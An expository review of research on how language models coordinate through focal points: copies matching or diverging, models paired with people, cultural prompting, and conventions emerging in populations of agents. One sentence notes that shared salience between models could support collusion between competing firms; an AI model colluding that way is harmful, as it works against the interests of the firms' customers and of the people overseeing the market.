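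It is unclear how far this extends beyond familiar questions. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models from seven developers. The models' coordination rates ranged from 0.62 to 0.85, with no systematic difference between developers. But players in these games saw what had happened in earlier rounds, so they could learn from experience as well as rely on what stood out. By contrast, *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* reports that leading models fail to coordinate even in very simple environments from research on zero-shot coordination. If those environments resemble the game with ten unlabelled levers, knowledge of human culture would be of little help in them.

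### Why similarity makes it harder to differ

A developer who asks a model for a distinctive project name is in effect playing a divergence game with everyone else who makes a similar request. In another self-published test, *Why AI gives everyone the same name*, Schipper (2026) gave ten naming tasks to 19 models. One name the models often suggested was Ledgerly. The number of projects with that name on the code-hosting site GitHub rose from 10 to 803 in 2026, although the count doesn't show how many came from a model.

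In principle, differing is easier than matching. A player who picks a letter of the alphabet at random matches any partner only 4 per cent of the time and differs the other 96 per cent.

Copies of a model have difficulty choosing differently from each other because they don't choose at random. A model that always gives the same answer to the same prompt always matches its copy. More generally, anything that concentrates a model's answers on fewer options makes it easier to match a copy and harder to differ from one.

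As with mixed pairs from two cultures, different models can't, on average, agree more often than copies do. Mixing models was therefore certain to lower agreement in both games, and the experiment shows by how much. Using different models cut the failure rate in the divergence game by two-thirds, from 27 to 9 per cent, but lowered the success rate in the matching game by 19 percentage points.

More thought doesn't help two players choose differently if they think alike. A model that needs an unusual letter may reject A and choose Q because it is rare, but its copy can do the same. In the divergence game, Q made up 32.7 per cent of the models' letters and September 29.8 per cent of their months. Rejecting Q as too obvious an alternative to A would help only if the copy didn't also reject it.

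*Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination* (2026) uses a divergence game with two players and two actions to illustrate the problem. The players could succeed if one acted first and the other responded. But if they are identical and see the same things, deciding who goes first poses the same problem, so they still need something random.

People can fall into this trap as well. Heath, Ho and Berger (2006), in *Focal points in coordinated divergence*, gave 13 problems, most of them Schelling's, to people who had to match or avoid members of a majority group. The success rates all require the right result with two other players at once:

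| Goal | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| Match the majority | 25.8% |
| Match the majority and avoid the minority | 25.5% |
| Match the minority and avoid the majority | 15.8% |
| Only avoid the majority | 82.1% |

Members of the minority who had to match each other needed a focal point that the majority would not choose. They sometimes found one by choosing the opposite of the obvious answer. In the second ballot, most of the majority voted for Robinson, the leader, while 40 per cent of the minority voted for White, who had come last. In other problems, the second most obvious answer was also a plausible choice, which may be why this goal was the hardest.

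People who only had to avoid the majority are the closest comparison with the divergence game, although their task was easier because the majority was trying to be predictable. On open questions, their answers varied widely, with proposals to meet at 9:01 p.m. or 11:38 a.m., or at a noodle shop. When they had to choose one of five US presidents, 63 per cent named the obscure James Buchanan. That was a good way to avoid people who were choosing Washington, but if they had been trying to avoid each other, two of them would have picked the same president about 45 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for random choice.

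People who try to choose something obscure can therefore also arrive at the same answer. The open questions in Ballestero and colleagues' experiment probably favoured people, who could draw on different memories and experiences. Copies of a model share the same training, and in this experiment they also had the same instructions.

Shared salience can also support coordination that nobody else wants, such as collusion between competing firms.

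### What changed agreement and what did not

Ballestero and colleagues tested whether the models have trouble in the divergence game because they can't produce enough answers. They asked each model to list 100 valid answers, or all of them for letters and months, and then to choose one from its list at random. Most models could produce close to 100 answers for most categories.

When models chose from lists they had made themselves, agreement between copies fell from 27 to 12 per cent, and agreement between different models fell from 9 to 4 per cent. So the models could have done much better in the divergence game. Random choices from complete, identical lists would agree only about 2 per cent of the time, so the models still weren't choosing evenly. When one copy chose from its list and another answered the ordinary divergence question, they agreed only 4 per cent of the time, about as rarely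 as people, partly because they were using different methods.

The researchers also changed the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's choice of each word is. At the lowest setting, copies agreed significantly more often in all three tasks. At the highest, they agreed somewhat less often, but the difference was not significant. At both extremes, copies were still better than people at matching and worse at diverging.

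Telling models who their partner was made little difference on average. In the main experiment, they knew only that it was another language model. Telling them it was an identical copy raised agreement by 1.7 percentage points when they tried to match and lowered it by 2.0 when they tried to differ. Telling them it was a person raised agreement by about one point in both games. None of these changes was statistically significant. However, models that don't write out their reasoning before answering got significantly better at differing when told they were playing a copy.

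Telling the models that they were playing a copy had a larger effect on what they wrote. They discussed choosing at random more often in the divergence game, and looked more often for a uniquely obvious answer in the matching game. This again suggests that models take account of their partner but don't always make better choices as a result.

Another way to make copies less alike is to give them different personas. Ballestero and colleagues told models that they were playing on behalf of someone whose age, gender, occupation, ethnicity and education matched those of one of 50 human participants. Copies then behaved somewhat more like people, but were still much worse at diverging. When different models played together, the personas made them worse at matching and no better at diverging, so varied backgrounds in the instructions are a poor substitute for real differences between players.

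Even real differences between models don't help with every task. *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (2026) reports that mixing models in a group made their guesses more varied but didn't improve the group's results. Members had to adjust to each other after receiving feedback, and starting from different answers wasn't enough for that.

### Newer models and private sources of chance

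Some more recent models still have this problem. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on games with payoff tables and told each that its partner was the same model. They scored the best joint outcome as 1, a standard equilibrium as 0 and the worst outcome as −1. Several small open models scored below −0.5 in games that rewarded the players for choosing different actions, although they did well when both had to choose the same one.

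In this test, models reported a probability for each action, and the researchers calculated the average result. A model therefore only had to state the probabilities, not make a random choice itself. The low scores suggest that these models instead put most of their probability on the same action as their copy.

The two leading models in the test, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, did far better. GPT-5.6 Luna scored at least 0.86 in the games that rewarded different actions. Two identical players with identical information couldn't get this close to the best outcome, because they would have no way to decide who should take which action. Something in the game must have distinguished the players, perhaps their positions as Player 1 and Player 2 in the payoff table. If so, the result shows that strong models can use a difference in roles, as people did with the disc nearer to them, but not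 that they can coordinate without one.

When nothing distinguishes the players from each other, they need to choose at random, and late-2026 models still do this badly without help. *Do Language Models Mix?* (Foster, 2026) tested six models, including Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one task, the models had to choose one letter with a stated probability and another letter the rest of the time. None did so reliably, even when they could see their earlier choices. Giving them a random number generator largely solved the problem.

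Foster also had the models play matching pennies, a game in which one player wins if the choices match and the other wins if they differ. In one version, the payoffs gave the player who wanted to match no reason to prefer either action, yet Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash each chose the first-listed action at least 96 per cent of the time. Two copies of any of these models would almost always make the same choice if they saw the same list. Even with the random number generator, most models remained predictable enough for an opponent to exploit, because they had to choose probabilities as well as act on them.

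The Claude copies in Artificial Wasteland's test seemed to understand that they needed chance. In the other groups, each copy had to choose a number from 1 to 100 that few of its group would choose:

| What the 40 copies had to work with | Most common answers | Different numbers chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Only the instructions | 60 (18 copies), 76 (5) | 14 |
| A warning that they all had the same surroundings | 58 and 86 (9 each) | 14 |
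| A private code for each copy | None chosen more than twice | 32 |
| A list in a different order for each copy | None chosen more than three times | 31 |
| Permission to use tools | None chosen more than four times | 33 |

Forty random draws would produce 33 different numbers on average. When given only the instructions, most copies looked for a source of randomness and calculated a number from the session identifier, but all 40 had the same identifier, and 18 of them arrived at 60. Two copies chose the same number about 22 per cent of the time, close to the 27 per cent agreement that Ballestero and colleagues found for older models on different questions.

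The warning about shared surroundings cut this roughly in half, but many copies still chose the same number as each other, just a different one than before. Once each copy had something that the others didn't, or could use a computer to generate a random number, their choices were spread out about as well as dice rolls. The website's predictions were fixed before the test, but the test used only one Claude model on one night.

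The copies' ordinary preferences caused a more practical problem. When 40 copies each chose one of the website's 12 real projects to work on that night, without trying to match or differ, all chose the same one. One copy's explanation was that it could finish and check that project in a single night. That was a sensible reason for one copy, but 40 copies making the same choice would have left the other 11 projects with nobody working on them.

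## Language models matched with people

When copies of Claude all name 42 because they wrongly think it is their usual answer, they still match each other. This doesn't help a person playing with one of them, who needs it to choose what people choose. A high agreement rate among models therefore doesn't show that a model will match people.

Suppose that people and models choose between A and B as follows (the figures are invented):

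| | Share choosing A | Share choosing B | Agreement within the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.68 |
| Models | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.82 |

The cross-agreement, the chance that a person and a model match, is

```
0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.26
```

Members of each group coordinate well with each other, but a mixed pair would agree almost twice as often by tossing coins. If all the models chose B, their rate of agreement with each other would rise to 1, and their rate of agreement with people would fall to 0.2.

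The results of Ballestero and colleagues leave a similarly wide range for how often people and models would agree. In their matching task, people agreed with each other 31 per cent of the time, and copies of a model agreed 72 per cent of the time. The rate of agreement between two groups can't exceed the square root of the product of the rates within each group, which is about 47 per cent here, but it can be as low as zero. A person could therefore match a model more often than they match another person, or never match it.

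### The Amsterdam and Nottingham questions

Aharon and colleagues gave more than 20 language models the same pick, guess and coordinate tasks that Bardsley and co-authors had given people in Amsterdam and Nottingham, using the same questions with 90 runs per question. The main analysis covers open models from the Llama 3, Qwen 2 and GPT-oss families, which are well behind the leading models of late 2026. Aharon and colleagues also tested a few proprietary models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro, on a smaller scale.

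They compared four sets of instructions. The plain version described the task and said that the partner was another language model. A second version also recommended choosing an option entirely different from the others, and a third listed the four properties that Kraus and her co-authors had used to find focal points. The "culture" version told the model that it and its human partner were both from Amsterdam or Nottingham, and that it should choose what they would both like. These are the normalised coordination indices for the matching task, on which random choice scores about 1:

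| Instructions | Llama, Amsterdam | Qwen, Amsterdam | Llama, Nottingham | Qwen, Nottingham |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 2.24 | 1.92 | 2.50 | 2.14 |
| Choose the most different option | 2.39 | 2.17 | 2.29 | 1.69 |
| Four properties | 2.17 | 2.08 | 2.05 | 1.77 |
| Culture | 2.59 | 2.80 | 2.66 | 2.31 |
| People, for comparison | 1.85 | 1.85 | 2.18 | 2.18 |

With plain instructions, the models matched each other about as well as people did, or better. Much of this agreement was there even when they weren't trying to match. On the Amsterdam questions, the Llama models scored 2.02 when they were just picking, while people scored 1.12.

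None of these scores shows whether the models gave the same answers as people. For that, one has to look at individual questions.

### Four questions with different answers

| Options | What most people chose when predicting or matching someone | What models tended to choose |
|---|---|---|
| Friday lunchtime, Monday morning, Saturday night, Sunday night, Wednesday evening | Saturday night | Two different answers |
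| Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada, Ontario | Florida | Colorado |
| 1978, 1979, 1980, 1981, 2000 | 2000 | 1979, in many cases |
| Winning champagne, chocolate, money, nothing or a trophy | Money | Chocolate |

People agreed most on the question about prizes. They scored 4.33 out of 5 when they tried to match, which implies that about 93 per cent of them chose money. The models scored 2.71 and most often chose chocolate, which would match at most 7 per cent of these people. The models scored slightly higher, 2.80, when they were just picking a prize, so trying to match didn't help them agree even with each other.

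Aharon and colleagues think people preferred money because of some distinctive attribute rather than because of culture. A simpler explanation is that money was the option people were most likely to favour. People who were just picking spread their choices more widely, but someone who had to bet on another person's choice would still have bet on money.

When the options were years, many models chose 1979 because it is the only prime number on the list. Most people wouldn't know that 1979 is prime or expect a stranger to know it. People mostly chose 2000, the start of a new millennium and the only option that wasn't part of a run of four consecutive years. Many of those who were just picking a year, without trying to match anyone, preferred 1981. Aharon and colleagues suggest that something notable happened in Nottingham that year, but many of the participants may also have been born then.

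On the question about places, the models chose the first option almost every time. When the instructions recommended the most different option, they switched to Ontario, the only one that isn't a US state. Their matching score was then 2.86, almost identical to people's 2.88, but the two groups had different focal points. People had mostly chosen Florida, and a score of 2.88 with five options means that no more than about 30 per cent of people can have chosen Ontario.

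The same instructions raised the models' score on the prizes from 2.71 to 3.25, which Aharon and colleagues describe as approaching human performance. But the models' most salient answer was now winning nothing, the only option without a reward. They got better at matching each other by switching to another answer that people hardly ever gave.

### First options, middle options and longer reasoning

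Models often explained that they had chosen the first option because another language model would probably choose it too. Aharon and colleagues consider this rule largely uninformative. That seems too harsh for two models that see the same list, since the rule leads both to the same option. But it doesn't help a model match a person who is thinking about beaches and theme parks, and it can fail between models if their lists are in different orders.

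The models also chose central options, those around which the others are arranged symmetrically, more often than people did. Aharon and colleagues think this tendency explains why the models did less well on the Nottingham questions. People notice order and symmetry too, as Schelling's grid showed, but on these questions they relied more on what the words refer to and on shared knowledge and tastes.

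Aharon and colleagues tested GPT-oss-120B at low, medium and high reasoning effort and found that more reasoning did not clearly help it overcome such habits. Some of its written reasoning suggests why. With the culture instructions and high effort, the model often chose 1978 because Nottingham Forest, a local football club, won the league that year. The fact is correct, but people from Nottingham preferred 2000, 1981 and 1980.

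A model that searches longer finds more reasons an option is special, but its partner is less likely to think of the later ones, such as Kraus and Rosenschein's argument for 16–84. Extra reasoning helps only if the model uses it to rule out reasons the partner wouldn't think of.

An unusual reason can lead to a common answer. GPT-oss-120B also chose red from a list of five colours because it is Nottingham Forest's colour. Aharon and colleagues count this as overthinking too, but red was the most common answer in the 1994 matching group and among students in Norwich who chose from a list.

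Reasoning about the partner seems more useful than reasoning about the options. *Playing repeated games with large language models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2025) found that language models did poorly in games that require coordination, such as the Battle of the Sexes. GPT-4 coordinated more successfully with people when the researchers had it predict the other player's move before choosing its own. These games were repeated, so the model could base its prediction on the person's earlier moves, whereas in a single round with a stranger it would have only its general knowledge of people.

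### Telling a model where its partner lives

The culture instructions worked best on the question about times of the week. With these instructions, the models chose Saturday night in nearly every run and scored 4.74 out of 5 when trying to match. The change also made them better at matching a human partner, because an overwhelming majority of people had chosen Saturday night.

The same instructions didn't lead the models to choose Florida. Aharon and colleagues conclude that models can use a cultural preference when it is obvious but sometimes miss a less obvious one. Florida is well known as a holiday destination, so the models may have had that information but failed to identify it as the basis for their choice.

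It isn't clear which of three changes to the instructions made the difference. They named a city, replaced the model partner with a human one, and told the model to think about what people would like. Ballestero and colleagues found that only telling models they were playing with a person had no significant effect on how often copies agreed. That makes the other two changes more likely causes, but the models in that experiment could have changed their answers and still agreed just as often.

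The instructions also seem to produce a stereotype of a population rather than a sample of it. People in Nottingham scored 1.20 when they were just picking, while models told to pick as a person from Nottingham scored about 2.5. On the question about times of the week, the models scored 4.67. This stereotyping would be a serious fault in a survey that used models in place of people. It matters less when a model is trying to match someone, because the model does best by always giving the most common human answer.

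However, the stereotype has to be accurate. A model trying to match the Israeli students who answered Schelling's grid puzzle, and knowing only that they wrote from right to left, might choose the upper right corner. It would match 40 per cent of them, but it would have matched 49 per cent if it had ignored the information and chosen the upper left.

Matching people in Amsterdam and Nottingham is also a fairly easy test of cultural knowledge, since both cities are in Western Europe and the models answered in English. Success with Saturday night doesn't show that a model could find the focal point of students in Beijing or farmers in Uttar Pradesh, or that it would choose the same answer if asked in another language.

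### Mixing people's answers with a model's

Aharon and colleagues came closest to measuring how well people and models would match by combining their answers. They took samples from people, from GPT-oss-120B, and from both together, and calculated how far the index of the mixed sample differed from that of people alone. These are the differences for the matching task:

| Instructions | Amsterdam | Nottingham |
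|---|---|---|
| Plain | −0.54 | −0.87 |
| Choose the most different option | +0.01 | −1.04 |
| Four properties | −0.06 | −0.66 |
| Culture | −0.09 | −0.49 |

With plain instructions, adding the model's answers clearly lowered agreement. Other instructions almost eliminated the drop in Amsterdam, but in Nottingham the best of them still left a gap of about half a point. None raised the index clearly above the human level.

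A mixed sample isn't a direct measure of cross-agreement, because two answers drawn from it may both come from people or both from the model. If half the answers come from each, then

```
agreement in the mixed sample = ¼ × agreement among people
                              + ¼ × agreement among models
                              + ½ × cross-agreement
```

In the example with A and B, this gives 0.17 + 0.205 + 0.13, or about 0.51. A mixed sample would therefore look no worse than a coin toss, although a person and a model match only 26 per cent of the time. A model that gives nearly the same answer every time can even raise the mixed sample's index while rarely matching people's answers.

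Rearranging the formula gives a rough estimate of the cross-agreement. It requires the model's agreement with itself, so suppose that GPT-oss-120B scored about the same as the Llama and Qwen models. On the same scale, where 1 is chance, the estimates are:

| Instructions | Person with model, Amsterdam | Person with model, Nottingham |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.6 to 0.7 | 0.3 to 0.5 |
| Culture | 1.2 to 1.3 | 1.0 to 1.1 |
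| Two people, for comparison | 1.85 | 2.18 |

With plain instructions, a person and the model would have matched less often than by choosing at random. This would be true even if the model's score for agreeing with itself had been much lower, at 1.5. With the culture instructions, the estimated rate rises to chance or slightly above, but remains well below the rate for two people.

The plain instructions did not fairly test whether the model could match people, because they told it to match another language model. The people had been trying to match other people, so the low estimates show that the two groups had different focal points when each tried to match its own kind. The culture instructions did ask the model to match a person, so the low scores there are stronger evidence that this model, at least, has difficulty matching people.

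### Games on a board

GPT-oss-120B did much better with people in the Bargaining Table game, where the focal point is to assign each disc to the nearer square. Aharon and colleagues tested mixed pairs directly by scoring the model's choices against those that people had made in the same games. The model earned 29.1 points in the blue position and its human partners earned 31.7. Their total of 60.8 is 18 per cent more than two people earned together. The program that always followed nearness scored only slightly higher, at 65.6, so most of the remaining shortfall came from people's choices rather than the model's.

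Using a larger model increased the human partner's points more than the model's own. With the smaller GPT-oss-20B, people earned between 9.6 and 26.4 points on average, depending on the instructions. With GPT-oss-120B, they earned between 30.2 and 33.3. The models' own averages ranged from about 24 to 30 at either size.

One version of the instructions told the model to maximise its own payoff. Even so, the human partners of the larger model, GPT-oss-120B, never averaged less than 30 points, whereas the simple program that claimed every disc had left its partners with −11. That program had earned 37.5 points, while GPT-oss-120B never averaged more than 29.1. The model evidently either didn't detect that people were generous enough to exploit or didn't act on it.

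The model received the coordinates of the discs and squares as text, and these contained most of the relevant information in this game. It didn't have to know anything about Nottingham or what people like to win. That may explain why the same model could be a good partner here and a poor one on the questions. But generosity also earned points, so points aren't a pure measure of how often the players agreed.

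### Missing hikers

Aharon and colleagues also tried to apply focal points to rescue work. They gave a language model a terrain map for each of 65 real cases in which a hiker had gone missing. The map showed the starting point for the search and features such as trails, roads, streams and lakes. The model had to name the one spot where searchers were most likely to find the hiker, and the researchers measured the distance from that spot to where the hiker was actually found. They compared plain instructions with four versions that directed the model's attention to human movement and prominent features of the terrain.

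Across all the cases, the best of the four versions reduced the average error by only 11 metres. It helped more when the hiker had turned up near something conspicuous, such as a trail junction or an isolated lake:

| Cases | Number | Average error, plain instructions | Average error, best version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conspicuous, according to GPT-5.5 | 36 | 2,580 m | 2,410 m |
| Conspicuous, according to Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 19 | 3,086 m | 2,882 m |

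In the remaining cases, the four versions usually made the predictions worse.

These improvements are about 7 per cent and would be hard to use in practice. GPT-5.5 and Gemini sorted the cases using maps that showed where the hiker had been found. A rescue team doesn't have that map, so it can't know whether the special instructions will help or mislead. The researchers also tried four versions and highlighted the best. After a standard correction for four attempts, the result for GPT-5.5's cases would still be significant, but the result for Gemini's 19 cases, which had a p-value of 0.026, would not.

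The two models differed on which cases were conspicuous. From the same maps, GPT-5.5 picked out nearly twice as many endpoints as salient enough to search.

This experiment tests prediction rather than mutual matching. The hikers weren't trying to guess where a language model would look, and many may have had no choice about where they stopped. The task is more like guessing what a picker chose than like the one facing Schelling's couple in the department store. A closer test of matching would use lost people who try to go where searchers will expect them, or two search teams that have lost contact and must pick the same place.

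### A person and a model in the same conversation

Another way to see whether people and models find the same things salient is to have them describe ambiguous pictures to each other. In *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions*, Jones, Lombardi and colleagues (2026) used ten figures made of simple geometric shapes. One player described a figure and the other had to pick it out. The players took turns describing, went through all ten figures five times, and learned after each turn whether they had succeeded. Each pair was two people, two copies of GPT-5, or a person and GPT-5, and the people didn't know which kind of partner they had.

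| Pair | Correct in the first round | Correct in the fifth round |
|---|---|---|
| Two people | 81% | 93% |
| Two copies of GPT-5 | 56% | 99% |
| A person and GPT-5 | 54% | about 70% |

The first round is closest to a meeting of strangers, but its results are hard to interpret. Pairs of GPT-5 copies did about as badly as the mixed pairs, so the model may simply have had trouble with the pictures. The later rounds are more informative, because human pairs and GPT-5 pairs both developed a shared way of naming the figures, while mixed pairs mostly didn't.

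People usually described a figure by comparing it to something, such as an ice skater, while GPT-5 listed the triangles and diamonds in it. Between people, 68 per cent of messages relied purely on such comparisons, compared with only 5 per cent between copies of GPT-5. When a person proposed a short name for a figure, GPT-5 often didn't adopt it. When GPT-5 described the same figure to a person again, the new description didn't depend on whether the previous one had worked.

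In a second experiment, the researchers told GPT-5 to use comparisons and keep its messages short. More than half of its human partners now thought it was a person. Accuracy improved somewhat but stayed well below that of human pairs. A model can apparently learn to talk about "a leaping dancer" without seeing the dancer in the same figures as its partner. Jones and colleagues conclude that partners also need similar habits of interpretation. This would help explain why telling a model to look for the odd one out doesn't make it choose the one a person would.

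*TUX* (2026) proposes a measure of such similarity for individual pairs. It borrows from the party game Wavelength, in which players place a cue on a scale between two opposites. A person and a model each place the same cues without seeing the other's answers, and the measure is how close their placements are. Its advantage over a mixed sample is that it compares the person with the model directly. It also gives credit for near misses, which earn nothing in a pure coordination game.

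### What people expect of an AI partner

People may play differently with a model than with each other, so even a model that could predict exactly how people match each other might not predict how they will play with it. Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, with 2,905 people who played several games online. In one game, two players each chose from Mercury, Venus, Earth, Mars and Saturn. Both earned 5 units if they matched and 2 if they didn't. Sometimes ChatGPT chose on behalf of the other player, who still received the money.

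When people knew that another person had chosen, 69 per cent gave the most common answer, compared with 60 per cent when they knew that ChatGPT had chosen. In an earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Triggers Welfare-Reducing Decisions in Humans*, Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2024) identify that answer as Earth. They estimate that two people would earn 8.7 per cent less if each played as they would with ChatGPT. If the other answers were spread evenly, the chance of a match would fall from about 0.50 to 0.40.

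People had some reason for doubt, because ChatGPT rarely chose Earth. But avoiding Earth helps only if players know what the model will choose instead, and they received no feedback from which to learn this. The model was also an early version, from January 2023, and was instructed to pretend to be a person.

A separate group of 647 people tried to tell ChatGPT's decisions from human ones. In the planet game, they were right less than half the time, perhaps because they took Earth for ChatGPT's answer and something less obvious for a person's. If the players thought the same way, they avoided Earth for some reason other than expecting ChatGPT to avoid it. They may have trusted ChatGPT less in general, as their questionnaire answers suggest.

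Dvorak and colleagues found that when players didn't know whether a person or ChatGPT had chosen, they behaved much as they would with a person, even though they expected others to hand over decisions to ChatGPT. Telling people that their partner is an AI can therefore remove a focal point they would otherwise have used.

Barak and Costa-Gomes (2025), in *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*, found that people had more favourable expectations of language models. In groups of three, 72 students each chose a number from 0 to 100, and the winner was whoever came closest to two-thirds of the group's average. If everyone reasons this through and expects the others to do so, everyone chooses 0. The students chose 29 on average when playing with other students and 23 when playing with ChatGPT and Claude, and the share choosing 0 rose from 4 to 15 per cent.

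Of the 11 students who chose 0 against the models, six said the models could reason their way to it, and four expected the models to cooperate so that everyone could share the prize. Both models chose 50. The students still won, because any number below 50 wins against two players who choose 50. In a matching game, the same mistake would have lost them the whole prize.

A weakness of the experiment is that the students always played the human version first and might have chosen lower numbers the second time anyway. The difference in averages is also no longer significant if the one session that began with the human version of this game is excluded. The models, GPT-3.5 and Claude 2, were much weaker than current ones, which might well choose a lower number.

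People may also expect an AI to match their choice without their help. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026) describes experiments in which people could give up a guaranteed reward in the hope that a system had predicted they would do so. They did this more often when the system was an AI than when it was a random generator, and they believed the AI could predict their choices. Someone with that belief has less reason to look for a focal point. They might pick their favourite planet and trust the model to predict it, while the model picks Earth because most people do.

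Expectations matter less when the partners can talk. In *Playing Against the Machine* (2026), people played a repeated prisoner's dilemma with an AI or another person. A single exchange of messages increased cooperation with the AI. When the players could send messages in every round, people cooperated about 8 percentage points more with the AI than with a person. They also wrote more to the AI about payoffs and whether promises were credible, while their messages to other people were short.

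## Shared names and habits in groups of AI agents

Players who meet repeatedly don't need an obvious answer, because they can repeat whatever worked last time. For example, pairs of GPT-5 copies gradually developed a shared way of naming shapes. In a larger group, each member meets many partners and never sees the whole group, so it is less clear that everyone will end up with the same habit.

The standard model of this problem is the naming game, in which members of a population meet in random pairs and try to use the same name for something. Baronchelli, Felici and colleagues (2005), in *Sharp transition towards shared vocabularies in multi-agent systems*, studied a version with very simple agents. One agent says a name. If its partner already knows that name, both forget every other name they had for the thing. Otherwise, the partner adds the name to its list. Many names are in use at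 first, but each success removes some of them, and eventually the population switches to a single name. The switch is sharper in larger populations.

Baronchelli (2026) describes a version of the experiment with people that he and Damon Centola published in 2015. Pairs earned a reward if they gave the same name to a face. One name spread to the whole group when anyone could meet anyone else, but different names could persist in different parts of the group when people met only certain others.

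### A group of copies chooses a letter

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, had groups of 24 copies of a language model play the game. At each meeting, two copies each chose one of ten letters. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each copy saw the letters in a new random order every time, so two copies could not coordinate by picking the first letter listed. Each copy also saw the choices and points from its last five meetings, but was not told that it belonged to a group.

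If the partner chooses a letter with probability p, choosing the same letter is worth

```
100p − 50(1 − p) = 150p − 50
```

If partners are equally likely to choose any of ten letters, a player loses 35 points per meeting on average. Choosing a letter gains points on average once more than a third of partners use it.

Groups of Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet agreed on a letter by about the fifteenth round. Groups of Llama 2, the oldest and weakest of the four models, took longer. Groups of up to 200 copies and groups that chose from all 26 letters also agreed.

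When the groups could choose from the whole alphabet, they consistently settled on A, because most copies chose it at their first meeting. A was a focal point that became a convention. When they chose from the list of ten letters, which didn't include A, different runs ended on different letters.

### A preference that the first choice does not reveal

Some of the ten letters still won more often than others, and the favourites varied from model to model. Copies of Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 already preferred certain letters at their first meeting. Copies of Llama 2 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had no significant preference then, but their groups also favoured particular letters.

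To find out how this happens, Ashery and colleagues reduced the list to Q and M. In 10,000 trials, a copy of Llama 3.1 with no history chose M 50.8 per cent of the time, which is not significantly different from half. By its third meeting, it chose M 56 per cent of the time. Copies usually kept a letter that had just matched and switched after a miss, but they didn't treat the two letters alike:

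| First two meetings | What the copy does next | If it began with M | If it began with Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed, switched, missed again | Returns to its first letter | 85% | 45% |
| Matched, then missed | Switches letter | 84% | 94% |
| Missed, switched, then matched | Keeps its new letter | 99.6% | 100% |
| Matched twice | Keeps its letter | 99.9% | 98.9% |

M has at least a slight advantage in every row. As more copies choose M, more of their partners succeed with it and keep choosing it, so the group tends to settle on it.

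Ashery and colleagues describe this as a collective bias that can emerge without individual bias, but they tested individual bias only in a copy's first choice. The table shows how single copies respond to different histories, so a researcher could have found the preference by giving one copy invented histories, without running a group. The result does show that asking a model a question without any history isn't enough to predict what its copies will settle on. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) found in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* that changing the group's size could also strengthen, create or reverse a bias.

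### Overturning an established letter

A group that has settled on a letter normally keeps it. Ashery and colleagues tested how firmly by starting with groups whose members remembered only one letter and adding committed agents that always chose the other. In theoretical models, a committed minority of 10 to 40 per cent can change a group's convention, and in an experiment with people the threshold was about 25 per cent.

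Among language models, the share of committed agents needed to overturn a group's convention ranged from 2 per cent for Llama 3, a single agent in a group of 48, to 67 per cent for Llama 2. Groups of Llama 3.1 abandoned the weaker of the two letters without any committed agents. Overturning the letter that groups tended to favour took a larger share, although both letters carried the same reward. *Indirect tipping* (2026) reports that the necessary share converges as populations grow from 100 to 10,000 agents.

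### Following a majority

In the naming game, agents see only their own recent meetings. *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, 2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2026) describes an experiment in which agents could instead see what everyone else had chosen. Half the agents started with one of two meaningless options and half with the other. At each step, a randomly chosen agent saw a list of the others' current choices and said which option it wanted to support. The agents had no memory, and they were neither rewarded for agreeing nor told to agree.

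Let m be the first option's lead, meaning its share of the group minus the other option's share. For nine of the ten models, the probability that an agent chose the first option approximately followed the formula

```
P(m) = ½ × [tanh(βm) + 1]
```

where β is what De Marzo and colleagues call the majority force. Suppose that 60 per cent of a group supports the first option, so that m is 0.2:

| Majority force β | Chance that the next agent chooses the first option |
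|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 55% |
| 1 | 60% |
| 2 | 69% |
| 3 | 77% |

A small lead tends to grow if β is above 1 and shrink if it is below 1. Full agreement requires a higher β, because otherwise a few agents keep straying from the majority. The threshold for full agreement is roughly half the natural logarithm of the group's size, or about 2.0 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000.

In 20 simulations with 50 agents, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo always reached full agreement, while Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5 Turbo never did. For most models, the tendency to follow the majority weakened as groups grew, making agreement extremely unlikely beyond a certain size. De Marzo and colleagues estimated this limit at about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the tendency was still well above the threshold for agreement at 1,000 agents, the largest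 group they considered. They ran only one full simulation with 1,000 agents, using GPT-4 Turbo, so the evidence from full simulations at that size is thin.

Researchers haven't settled why larger groups weaken the force. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) attributes the limit to perception, reporting that models recognise a 75–25 majority at any group size but have more trouble with a narrow one in a long list. De Marzo and colleagues had considered a similar explanation but found no major change in performance on simple counting tasks. These findings are compatible if a model can count accurately when asked to, but doesn't count carefully when asked which option it supports.

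Agents can follow a majority only after others have chosen, whereas two people can use a focal point to both say heads on their first attempt, without seeing anyone's choice. A majority can also favor an option by chance. The groups started evenly split, so whichever option gained an early lead was likely to win, and another group could easily go the other way.

De Marzo and colleagues removed cues that could serve as focal points. When they called the options "yes" and "no", the models preferred "yes" so strongly that randomly swapping the names couldn't cancel the effect. They therefore used the letters k and z instead, and swapped them at random.

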